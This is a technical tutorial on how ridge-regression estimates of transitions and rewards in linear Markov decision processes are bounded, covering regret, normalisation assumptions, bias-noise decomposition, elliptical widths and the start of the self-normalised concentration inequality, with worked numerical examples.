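# How model-estimation error is bounded in linear Markov decision processes

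## Linear Markov decision processes and the error to be bounded

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In each state of an MDP, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a random next state. The agent does not know the probabilities of these moves and has to estimate them from experience. With a few hundred states, it can count how often each action in a state leads to each next state. If there are more states than it could ever visit, it needs a way to use experience in one state to estimate the probabilities in another.

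A linear MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are linear in a known vector of d numbers, called features, that describes each state-action pair. Under this assumption, an agent can learn to act well from a number of samples that depends on d and not on the number of states. The proofs all rely on bounding the gap between the estimated model's predictions about the next state and the truth.

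### Episodes, values and regret

In an episodic MDP, the agent starts each episode in some state $s_1$ and takes a fixed number of steps, $H$. At step $h$ it observes the state $s_h$, picks an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state $s_{h+1}$ drawn from the transition distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$. The reward function and transition distribution can change from step to step, so both carry the subscript $h$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

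A policy π assigns an action to every state at every step. Its value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step h to the end when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action-value function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. Since each reward is between 0 and 1, both functions lie between 0 and H.

One more piece of notation makes everything shorter. For any function V of the state, write

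$$(P_hV)(s,a) = \text{the average of } V(s') \text{ when } s' \text{ follows } P_h(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

The values then satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the reward now and the value of wherever the agent lands:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + (P_hV_{h+1}^\pi)(s,a), \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = Q_h^\pi(s,\pi_h(s)), \qquad V_{H+1}^\pi = 0.$$

For the optimal policy, with values $V^\star$ and $Q^\star$, the middle equation becomes $V_h^\star(s)=\max_a Q_h^\star(s,a)$. An agent that knew r and P could therefore find this policy by working backwards from step H to step 1. This procedure is called value iteration, and each application of the right-hand side is called a Bellman backup.

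Suppose an action gives a reward of 0.5 now, then leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Its value is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. An agent who believes the probability is 0.7 will compute 1.2. The error of 0.1 comes entirely from the transition estimate, and it affects the agent's decision only through the average of V, the value of the next state.

The usual yardstick for a learner is regret, the total value lost over K episodes compared with the optimal policy:

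$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_1^\star(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\right],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode k and $s_1^k$ the state in which that episode starts. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it. How fast regret must grow depends on the size of the problem. With S states, A actions and T = KH steps in total, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ on every finite MDP, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, recall from earlier work. That is a hopeless rate when S is huge. Jamieson, in *Linear Function Approximation*, a set of lecture slides, puts the number of possible Atari frames at about $10^{60{,}000}$. Any guarantee for problems of that kind has to come from structure.

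### The linear assumption

Let φ(s,a) be a feature vector of length d that the learner can compute for any state and action. An MDP is linear in φ if, for every step h, there are d unknown signed measures $\mu_h=(\mu_h^{(1)},\dots,\mu_h^{(d)})$ on the states and an unknown vector $\theta_h$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$ such that, for all s and a,

$$P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(\cdot)\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_h^{(i)}(\cdot),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle.$$

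A signed measure is like a probability distribution, except that it may give some sets of states negative weight and its total need not be 1. The features can be any function of the state, including a nonlinear one, because only the transition probabilities must be linear in φ. When there are finitely many states, the table of all transition probabilities, with one row per next state and one column per pair (s,a), has rank at most d, as Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft.

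A tabular MDP, which has finitely many states and actions and no further structure, is a linear MDP. Each pair (s,a) gets its own coordinate, so d = SA, and φ(s,a) is the one-hot vector with a 1 in that coordinate. The (s,a) coordinate of $\mu_h$ is $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$, and the (s,a) coordinate of $\theta_h$ is the reward. With 100 states and 5 actions, d = 500. This representation does not make learning easier, because no two pairs share a coordinate and data from one pair does not help estimate another. Since every tabular MDP is a linear MDP, any theorem about linear MDPs also holds for tabular ones, and known limits on tabular learning carry over to linear MDPs.

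State-action pairs share information when their features overlap. Suppose the entries of φ(s,a) are always nonnegative and sum to 1, and each $\mu_h^{(i)}$ is a probability distribution. Every transition is then a mixture of the same d unknown distributions, with known weights. For example, a delivery van's next position might follow one distribution when the roads are clear and another when they are blocked, with φ(s,a) giving the known probabilities of the two conditions. The van's position can be continuous. Suppose that, for some value function V, the average of V is 7.5 at a pair with weights (0.7, 0.3) and 5.5 at a pair with weights (0.3, 0.7). Solving the two linear equations gives averages of 9 for clear roads and 4 for blocked ones, so the average must be 6.5 at any pair with weights (0.5, 0.5), including pairs the van has never tried. In practice the 7.5 and the 5.5 are noisy, and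 most of the theory concerns the resulting error in the 6.5.

The features cannot be arbitrary vectors. Transition probabilities add up to 1, so every feature vector in a linear MDP must satisfy

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(\mathcal{S})=1,$$

where $\mu_h(\mathcal{S})$ is the vector of the d total masses, and $\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(B)$ must be nonnegative for every set B of states. The equation confines all features to one hyperplane that misses the origin. If some pair has the feature vector φ, no pair can have 2φ or −φ. On the simplex the constraint is just the statement that the weights sum to 1.

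Jin and colleagues credit the model to two older papers, though the connection is rather loose. Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, used least squares to fit value functions that are linear in the adjustable parameters. Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave conditions under which a form of Q-learning, which updates estimates of Q directly, converges when a linear combination of features approximates Q. Their convergence theorem assumes no linear structure in the transitions. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, used the factorisation of the transition probabilities, but assumed a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the learner queries. Jin and colleagues dropped the simulator, so the agent must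 reach informative states by its own actions, and proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

### Why every Bellman backup is linear

The following fact carries the rest of the theory. Take any bounded function V of the state and average it over the next state:

$$(P_hV)(s,a)=\int V(s')\,\langle\phi(s,a),d\mu_h(s')\rangle=\Big\langle\phi(s,a),\int V(s')\,d\mu_h(s')\Big\rangle.$$

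The feature vector does not depend on s′, so it comes out of the integral. What remains inside is a vector of d numbers, $w_{h,V}=\int V\,d\mu_h$, which does not depend on s or a. Adding the reward gives

$$r_h(s,a)+(P_hV)(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\;\theta_h+w_{h,V}\rangle.$$

So the Bellman backup of V is linear in φ for any function V. In particular, $Q_h^\pi$ is linear in φ for every policy π, since it is the backup of $V_{h+1}^\pi$.

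It is easy to miss how much "whatever V looks like" buys. A learner's own value estimates are not linear: they involve a maximum over actions, a cap at H and, in the algorithms that explore well, an extra bonus term for uncertainty. Brantley and Kakade, in *Linear MDPs*, stress that the function the learner has to fit is exactly linear all the same. Ordinarily, fitting a linear function to data from a nonlinear truth leaves a bias that no amount of data removes, and in value iteration this bias can build up over the H steps. In a linear MDP there is no such bias. The learner faces a well-specified linear regression at each step, with d unknown coefficients, and only noise and regularisation separate its estimate from the truth. (Whether something weaker than linear transitions would do is a separate matter; for transitions that are only nearly linear, some bias returns.)

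### How large the coefficients can be

Error bounds also need a limit on the size of $w_{h,V}$. Ridge regression, the estimator in nearly all of this work, pulls its coefficients towards zero, and the error from that pull grows with the length of the true coefficient vector. The form of the limit that the proofs use is

$$\|\phi(s,a)\|\le 1,\qquad \|\theta_h\|\le\sqrt d,\qquad \Big\|\int V\,d\mu_h\Big\|\le H\sqrt d\quad\text{for every } V \text{ with values in } [0,H].$$

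The √d factor comes from the tabular case, as *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) explains. With one-hot features, the vector $\int V\,d\mu_h$ lists the average of V over next states for each of the d state-action pairs. If V equals H everywhere, all d entries equal H and the vector's Euclidean norm is H√d. Any smaller constant would exclude tabular MDPs.

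Jin and colleagues instead require $\|\mu_h(\mathcal{S})\|\le\sqrt d$, which limits only the total mass, and directly conclude the bound $H\sqrt d$. This step is valid for nonnegative measures, because the integral of $V$ against $\mu_h^{(i)}$ is at most $H$ times the total mass of $\mu_h^{(i)}$, but it fails for signed measures, because large positive and negative parts can cancel in the total.

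The vector $\int V\,d\mu_h$ can be much longer than H√2 even when the vector of total masses has length at most √2. For example, suppose there are two possible next states, x and y, and two features. Let $\mu_h^{(1)}$ put weight 0.625 on each state, let $\mu_h^{(2)}$ put +100 on x and −100 on y, and let every feature vector have the form (0.8, b) with b between −0.005 and 0.005. The probability of x is then 0.5 + 100b, which lies between 0 and 1, so this is a valid transition model. The vector of total masses is (1.25, 0), which is within the limit √2. But for the function with V(x) = H and V(y) = 0, the vector $\int V\,d\mu_h$ is (0.625H, 100H), about seventy times as long as H√2.

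The gap is mostly a matter of wording. Agarwal and colleagues assume the bound on the integral directly, as do Brantley and Kakade. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) instead limits the mass of the measures after turning their negative parts positive, which rules out cancellation and implies the bound. Rescaling also removes the bad example. If the second feature is multiplied by 100 and the second measure is divided by 100, the transition probabilities stay the same, the features still have length below 1, and the offending vector becomes (0.625H, H), which has length about 1.18H.

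Such a change of units always exists. *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) contains a lemma showing this for any bounded set of features that spans all d dimensions. The rescaling takes the smallest-volume ellipsoid containing the features and stretches the space until that ellipsoid becomes the unit ball. Afterwards every feature has length at most 1, and any linear function of the features whose values stay within ±F has a coefficient vector no longer than F√d. The paper applies this to the total mass and the rewards, but it also applies to $\int V\,d\mu_h$, whose linear function $P_hV$ stays within [0, H]. The stretch depends only on the features, so one rescaling works for every V, and the stronger normalisation loses no generality either.

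That argument assumes that one can compute the ellipsoid for a fixed set of features. According to the contrastive-learning paper, there is no practical way to guarantee or even check the normalisation when a neural network learns φ and μ from data. The bounds therefore apply most cleanly to features fixed in advance.

The normalisation also implies that every feature vector has length at least $1/\sqrt d$, since $1=\phi^\top\mu_h(\mathcal{S})\le\|\phi\|\sqrt d$. The centre of the simplex, with all entries equal to $1/d$, attains this minimum.

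### Model error and total variation

The natural measure of how close an estimate $\hat P_h$ is to the true transitions $P_h$ is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any V with values in [0, H], the averages of V under the two distributions differ by at most H times this distance. If the distance is small, the estimated average of every such V is therefore nearly right.

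With very many states this is too much to ask, even when d = 1. Let the single feature be φ(s,a) = 1 for every pair, so that the next state always comes from one unknown distribution μ. Suppose μ is uniform over half of a million states, and the learner has no information about which half. After 10,000 samples it has seen at most 10,000 states. Each of the other 990,000 or more is in the half with nearly even odds, so any probability the learner assigns to it will be wrong by about one in a million on average. The expected total variation distance is therefore at least 0.49 for every estimator. For any number of samples, the same bound holds if the set of states is large enough. Linearity does not help, because μ still has one free parameter per state. Yang and Wang count S × d unknowns in general, which is infinite when there are infinitely many states.

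The average of a single fixed function is much easier to estimate. Let V be a function with values in [0, 10]. Hoeffding's inequality is the standard bound on how far a sample mean strays from its expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of V over n samples has error below $10\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, regardless of the number of states. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.14.

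Planning never calls for more than such averages. Suppose the agent runs value iteration with $\hat P_h$ in place of $P_h$ and obtains $\hat Q_h=r_h+\hat P_h\hat V_{h+1}$. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $Q_h^\star$ gives

$$\hat Q_h-Q_h^\star=(\hat P_h-P_h)\hat V_{h+1}+P_h\big(\hat V_{h+1}-V_{h+1}^\star\big).$$

The second term averages the error already present at step h+1, and taking the best action cannot enlarge that error. The first term, $(\hat P_h-P_h)V$ at the pair (s,a), is the model error, and it contains all the error introduced at step h. If it is at most ε at every pair and every step, the values at step 1 are off by at most Hε. The bound depends on $\hat P_h$ only through $\hat P_h V$, which is why Jin and colleagues can describe their method as "model-free" while Agarwal and colleagues present much the same computation as learning a model.

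Hoeffding's inequality is not enough, though, because the function to average, $\hat V_{h+1}$, comes from the same data as $\hat P_h$. In the example with a million states, suppose V equals 10 on the states the learner observed and 0 on all others. The empirical average of V is then 10, while the true average is at most 0.2. If the learner can choose any V after seeing the data, bounding the error again requires bounding the total variation distance.

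What rescues the argument is that the learner's value functions are not free. Those in the algorithm of Jin and colleagues all have the form

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\max_a\Big[\phi(s,a)^\top w+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\Big],\,H\Big\},$$

with a vector w, a d × d matrix Λ and a number β, so about d² parameters fix such a function however many states there are. In the one-feature example the restriction is extreme: φ equals 1 everywhere, every function of this form is constant, and the average of a constant needs no learning at all. The transition distribution remains unlearnable there, and it does no harm.

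The bound to prove then reads as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all states, actions, steps and episodes, and for the value functions V that the learner actually uses,

$$\big|\big((\hat P_h-P_h)V\big)(s,a)\big|\le\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

Here $\Lambda_h$ is the Gram matrix, λ times the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the learner's past data at step h. The square root is the elliptical width, which is small when φ(s,a) points in a direction with a lot of data. The inverse square of the width acts as an effective sample count m, so the right-hand side is β/√m, the same form as Hoeffding's bound. In the analysis of Jin and colleagues, the confidence radius β is of order dH up to logarithmic factors, whereas the corresponding factor in Hoeffding's bound for one fixed function at one fixed state-action pair is of order H.

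## Estimating transitions and rewards by ridge regression

We will bound the error of an estimate $\hat P_h$ obtained by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

Suppose the learner has finished n episodes, so it has seen n transitions at a fixed step h. Let $\phi_i$ be the feature vector of the state-action pair $(s_i,a_i)$ it visited at that step in episode i, and let $s'_i$ be the next state. We omit the subscript h for the rest of the section.

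### Regressing the next state on the features

Suppose there are finitely many states. To use states in the regression, we represent each state $x$ numerically by its one-hot vector $e_x$, which has one entry per state. Let $\mu$ also denote the matrix with one row per state and $d$ columns, so that $P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\mu\,\phi(s,a)$.

Suppose three next states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any single draw gives (1,0,0), (0,1,0) or (0,0,1), and the average over many draws is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In general, the average of $e_{s'_i}$ given the pair $(s_i,a_i)$ is exactly $\mu\phi_i$. Each observed next state is therefore a very noisy reading of a linear function of the features, and the natural estimate of μ is

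$$\hat\mu=\arg\min_{\mu}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\mu\phi_i-e_{s'_i}\big\|^2+\lambda\|\mu\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\mu\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of μ. At the minimum the derivative vanishes, which gives $\sum_i(\mu\phi_i-e_{s'_i})\phi_i^\top+\lambda\mu=0$. Collecting the terms in μ yields the closed form:

$$\hat\mu=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_{s'_i}\phi_i^\top\Big)\Lambda^{-1},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

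Without the penalty, the equation has many solutions until the observed features span all d directions. Any λ > 0 makes Λ invertible from the first episode on.

The matrix $\hat\mu$ has one row per state, but only the rows for states that occurred as next states need storing. Each row comes from a separate regression with its own 0/1 targets. If a state never occurred as a next state, all its targets are 0, so its row is 0. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this to store the estimate in memory proportional to the number of transitions. In the example with a million states and 10,000 samples, at most 10,000 rows are stored.

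### Averaging a value function with stored data

Planning needs only $\hat PV$, and for that the learner need not write down $\hat\mu$ at all. Since $e_{s'}^\top V=V(s')$,

$$(\hat PV)(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\mu^\top V=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i(s,a)\,V(s'_i),\qquad \alpha_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i.$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the values at the n observed next states. A past transition gets a large weight if its features resemble φ(s,a), and Λ⁻¹ corrects for how often each feature direction appeared in the data. The formula does not involve the number of states.

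The amount of computation does depend on the number of transitions, because V changes from episode to episode and the learner has to re-evaluate it at every stored next state. Each evaluation is a maximum over A actions, and computing the elliptical width for each action takes about d² operations. With d = 10, 5 actions and 10,000 stored transitions, this takes about five million operations at each step of each episode. Jin and colleagues count $d^2AKT$ operations over the whole run.

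Regressing the observed values $V(s'_i)$ on $\phi_i$ with the same penalty gives the same estimate without an explicit transition model. The coefficient vector is $\Lambda^{-1}\sum_i\phi_iV(s'_i)$, which equals $\hat\mu^\top V$. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) presents the estimate this way, on the grounds that μ has too many free parameters to learn directly. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the implicit model $\hat\mu$ to give a model-based analysis of the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, which had appeared purely value-based. The scalar regression also covers infinite state spaces, where the sum of squares over states no longer makes sense but the weighted sum of observed values does.

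An example with real numbers helps here. Take the delivery van, whose feature vector gives the probabilities of clear and blocked roads. Suppose the data hold 900 transitions from a pair with features (0.8, 0.2) and 25 from a pair with features (0.2, 0.8), and let λ = 1. Then

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}578&148\\148&53\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda^{-1}=\frac{1}{8730}\begin{pmatrix}53&-148\\-148&578\end{pmatrix}.$$

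To predict at (0, 1), where the roads are certainly blocked, the regression gives each of the 25 transitions from mostly blocked days a weight of 0.0496, for a total of 1.24. It gives each of the 900 transitions from mostly clear days a weight of −0.0003, for a total of −0.29. The prediction therefore extrapolates, moving the average of V from the mostly blocked days further away from the average on the mostly clear days.

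So $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is not a probability distribution. It gives negative weight to some next states, and its total mass here is 0.95. Every feature vector satisfies $\phi_i^\top\mu(\mathcal S)=1$, so $\sum_i\phi_i=(\Lambda-\lambda I)\mu(\mathcal S)$. The total mass of $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is therefore $1-\lambda\,\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu(\mathcal S)$, which differs from 1 only because of the ridge penalty.

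The ridge estimate $\hat P$ need not be a proper transition matrix. This does no harm in value iteration over H steps, because in the error recursion $\hat Q-Q^\star=(\hat P-P)\hat V+P(\hat V-V^\star)$ the error from the next step is multiplied by the true P, whose rows are probability distributions whatever $\hat P$ is. An off-the-shelf planner, however, requires a genuine MDP. *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) therefore samples at "anchor" state-action pairs, chosen so that the estimate is a proper transition matrix.

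### Splitting the error into bias and noise

Define the noise in observation i as what happened minus what was expected:

$$\xi_i=e_{s'_i}-P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i).$$

Its mean is zero given everything up to and including the choice of $a_i$. Substituting $e_{s'_i}=\mu\phi_i+\xi_i$ into the closed form gives

$$\hat\mu=\mu\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)\Lambda^{-1}+\sum_i\xi_i\phi_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}.$$

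The sum in the first bracket is $\Lambda-\lambda I$. Hence, with no approximation anywhere,

$$\hat\mu-\mu=-\lambda\mu\Lambda^{-1}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\phi_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues define the noise with the opposite sign, as P minus the one-hot vector, but their proof then substitutes P plus the noise for the one-hot vector, which is correct only under the definition above. The course slides *Exploration in Linear MDPs (Part II)* and Lin and colleagues both give the result with the consistent sign. This sign error does not affect the final bounds, which depend only on the size of the noise.

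Jin and colleagues describe the same split through an intermediate estimate $\bar P$, which the regression would return if each target were the true distribution $P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)$ instead of a single draw from it. The gap between $\hat P$ and $\bar P$ is entirely sampling noise. The gap between $\bar P$ and $P$ comes from the penalty, and would vanish if $\lambda$ were 0 and the data spanned all directions. Linearity matters for this second gap because it lets transitions from other state-action pairs be used to estimate $P$ at the pair in question.

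For a value function V, write $w_V=\mu^\top V$ for the true coefficient vector of PV. Multiplying the decomposition by V and φ(s,a) gives the model error at one pair:

$$\big((\hat P-P)V\big)(s,a)=\underbrace{-\lambda\,\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}w_V}_{\text{regularisation bias}}+\underbrace{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\big[V(s'_i)-(PV)(s_i,a_i)\big]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Both terms have the form $x^\top\Lambda^{-1}y$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each of them by $|x^\top\Lambda^{-1}y|\le\|x\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\|y\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$, where $\|x\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}$. In this notation, the elliptical width of a pair $(s,a)$ is $\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$.

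For the bias, every eigenvalue of Λ is at least λ, so $\|w_V\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\le\|w_V\|/\sqrt\lambda$. The normalisation of the linear MDP gives $\|w_V\|\le H\sqrt d$. Together,

$$\lambda\,\big|\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}w_V\big|\le\sqrt\lambda\,\|w_V\|\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\le H\sqrt{\lambda d}\;\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}.$$

For the noise, the same inequality separates the pair (s,a) from the data:

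$$\text{|noise|}\le\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\cdot\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\big[V(s'_i)-(PV)(s_i,a_i)\big]\Big\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}.$$

The second factor does not depend on s or a, so bounding the length of one d-dimensional random vector controls the error at every state and action, even if there are infinitely many. Any number that exceeds this length plus $H\sqrt{\lambda d}$ can serve as the confidence radius β. A self-normalised martingale inequality bounds the length for a fixed V, and a covering argument extends the bound to a V that depends on the data.

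A bound on the matrix $\hat\mu-\mu$ itself applies to every V at once. Lin and colleagues prove such a bound because their objectives depend on how often a policy visits each state. Its radius is of order √d up to logarithms and does not depend on the number of states. But the bound measures $\hat P-P$ by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared errors over states, which is a weak measure when there are many states. In the example with a million states, the next state is uniform over 500,000 of them, so 10,000 samples cover at most 2% of the true probability. The empirical distribution is then at a Euclidean distance of about 0.01 from the truth, although the total variation distance is about 0.98. A function V with values up to 10 can have a Euclidean length of 10,000, so Cauchy–Schwarz over states would bound the error in $\hat PV$ by 100, even though that error can never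 exceed 10.

### The Gram matrix and the effective sample count

The elliptical width appears in both bounds, so Λ contains most of what a learner knows about its own accuracy. For a unit vector u, $u^\top\Lambda u=\lambda+\sum_i(u^\top\phi_i)^2$ measures how strongly the past features pointed along u in total. The effective sample count $m=1/\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2$ equals $\lambda/\|\phi\|^2$ before any data. Each observation at φ raises m by exactly 1, because adding φφᵀ to Λ changes the squared width from $1/m$ to $1/(m+1)$. An observation at other features φ′ never lowers m, and it raises m if $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi'\neq 0$.

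In a linear MDP, m also has a ceiling. For any vector u, Cauchy–Schwarz gives $(\phi^\top u)^2\le\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2\,u^\top\Lambda u$. Take $u=\mu(\mathcal S)$, for which $\phi^\top u=1$ and every past observation also has $\phi_i^\top u=1$. Then $u^\top\Lambda u=\lambda\|u\|^2+n$, so

$$m\le n+\lambda\|\mu(\mathcal S)\|^2\le n+\lambda d.$$

Generalisation can make all the data count towards a state-action pair the learner has never tried, but n observations cannot count as more than n direct observations of that pair, plus a small allowance λd. This limit does not hold in ordinary regression, where one observation at a long feature vector can count as many at a short one. It holds in a linear Markov decision process because the transition probabilities must sum to 1.

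In the van example, V takes values between 0 and 10 and the earlier averages of 9 and 4 still hold, so $w_V=(9,4)$. The 925 transitions above give the following widths and biases at five feature vectors.

| Features φ | Observations at φ | Effective count m | Width | True PV | Bias | Bound on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 900 | 901.9 | 0.033 | 8.0 | −0.012 | 0.47 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 25 | 26.9 | 0.193 | 5.0 | −0.087 | 2.73 |
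| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 104.2 | 0.098 | 6.5 | −0.050 | 1.39 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 164.7 | 0.078 | 9.0 | +0.013 | 1.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 15.1 | 0.257 | 4.0 | −0.112 | 3.64 |

The 900 transitions at (0.8, 0.2) hardly help at (0.2, 0.8). They determine $0.8w_1+0.2w_2$ very precisely but leave the other combination of $w_1$ and $w_2$ undetermined. With another million transitions at (0.8, 0.2), m at (0.2, 0.8) would still be 26.9. The estimate is much better at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), although the van has never been there, because averaging the two estimates halves the error of the worse one, which is equivalent to having four times the data. At (0, 1) the regression has to extrapolate by a factor of 4/3 from the 25 observations, which reduces their effective count by about 40%.

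If each observed V(s′) has standard deviation σ around its mean, and the features do not depend on earlier outcomes, the noise in $\hat PV$ has a standard deviation of at most σ times the width. With σ = 2, this bound is 0.07 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.39 at (0.2, 0.8). A learner chooses its actions based on earlier outcomes, so its features do depend on them, and the general proof needs a martingale inequality.

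The bias bound, however, is loose by a factor of about 28 or more in every row. It is close to the actual bias only in directions without data, where Λ is nearly λI. With plenty of data in all directions, the bias shrinks like 1/m, while the bound shrinks only like 1/√m.

One-hot features show the same thing in the simplest setting. There Λ is diagonal and its entries are λ + N(s,a), where N(s,a) is the number of visits. The width is $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, or about 1/√N, and the estimate becomes

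$$(\hat PV)(s,a)=\frac{1}{N(s,a)+\lambda}\sum_{i:\,(s_i,a_i)=(s,a)}V(s'_i).$$

This estimate is the sample mean, pulled slightly towards zero. Its bias is exactly $-\lambda(PV)(s,a)/(N+\lambda)$, which is at most 0.1 in absolute value when H = 10, λ = 1 and N = 99. For the same values in a tabular problem with d = 500, the general bound on the bias is $10\sqrt{500}/\sqrt{100}$, or about 22, which is more than the largest possible value of V. The general bound stays useless until a pair has about d visits. This looseness is harmless in the proofs only because the noise term needs a factor of at least √d anyway, so the bias never determines the order of β.

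Some of the bias is avoidable. The penalty makes ridge regression underestimate even constant functions. For example, if V equals 10 everywhere, the van's regression returns 9.5 at (0, 1). The 2025 paper on average-reward problems subtracts V's value at the first state from V before the regression and adds it back afterwards. The regression then estimates constant functions exactly, and the size of the coefficients depends on the gap between the largest and smallest values of V. In the episodic problem that gap can be H, so the worst case does not improve.

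### The reward model

Rewards need much less work. Suppose the learner observes $R_i=\phi_i^\top\theta+\eta_i$, where the noise $\eta_i$ has mean zero and the observed reward stays between 0 and 1. The same regression with scalar targets gives

$$\hat\theta=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_iR_i,\qquad \phi^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)=-\lambda\,\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\theta+\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\eta_i.$$

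Since $\|\theta\|\le\sqrt d$, the bias is at most √(λd) times the width, which is smaller than the transition bound by a factor of H. The noise is also smaller, on the scale of 1 rather than H. More importantly, $R_i$ does not involve the learner's estimate of later values, so the bound does not have to hold uniformly over a class of functions, and the problem is the same as in a linear bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The confidence radius for rewards is of order √d up to logarithms, compared with dH for transitions. With d = 10 and H = 10, the transition radius is about 30 times as large.

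If rewards are deterministic, the reward observations have no noise, so the learner can recover θ exactly from d observations with linearly independent features by solving d linear equations.

This explains why authors treat rewards so differently without reaching different rates. Agarwal and colleagues take θ as known and estimate only the transitions. Neu and Pike-Burke also assume known rewards and remark that the extension to unknown ones is fairly straightforward. Jin and colleagues do not assume that θ is known. They regress the sum of the reward and the next value in one go:

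$$\hat w=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\big[r(s_i,a_i)+V(s'_i)\big].$$

A ridge solution is linear in its targets, so $\hat w=\hat\theta+\hat\mu^\top V$, and the joint regression gives the same estimate as two separate regressions on the same data with the same λ. Compared with the textbook's estimate, the only new error is that of $\hat\theta$, which in their setting of deterministic rewards is just the bias term. The true coefficient vector of the sum has length at most $(H+1)\sqrt{d}$, so the bound on the total bias grows from $H\sqrt{\lambda d}$ to $(H+1)\sqrt{\lambda d}$ times the width. Their constant is somewhat larger because they measure $\hat w$ against the coefficients of a fixed policy's value function, which leaves two regularisation terms, each at most $2H\sqrt{\lambda d}$ times the width.

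## The self-normalised concentration inequality

Ridge regression leaves one random quantity to bound. For a value function V with values in [0, H], write

$$\varepsilon_i=V(s'_i)-(PV)(s_i,a_i),\qquad Z_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\varepsilon_i,\qquad \Lambda_n=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

The self-normalised concentration inequality bounds $\|Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}$, which multiplies the elliptical width in the noise bound. Throughout this section, V is a single function that does not depend on the data.

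### Why the features cannot count as fixed

Suppose first that an experimenter fixes all the features before collecting any data. The noise terms are then uncorrelated. If each has variance at most σ², the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}^2\le\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i^\top\Lambda_n^{-1}\phi_i\le\sigma^2d.$$

However much data comes in, the squared length stays around σ²d.

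This argument fails when the learner picks its own actions, because its later features then depend on earlier noise. For example, suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learner tries an action at most twice, making the second try only if the first noise was +1. With probability 1/2 it stops after one try, and the average noise is −1. With probability 1/4 it draws +1 twice, averaging +1, and with probability 1/4 it draws one of each, averaging 0. The expected average is therefore −0.25, although every draw has mean zero. The number of tries can't be treated as a constant here, because whenever the learner makes only one try, its noise is −1.

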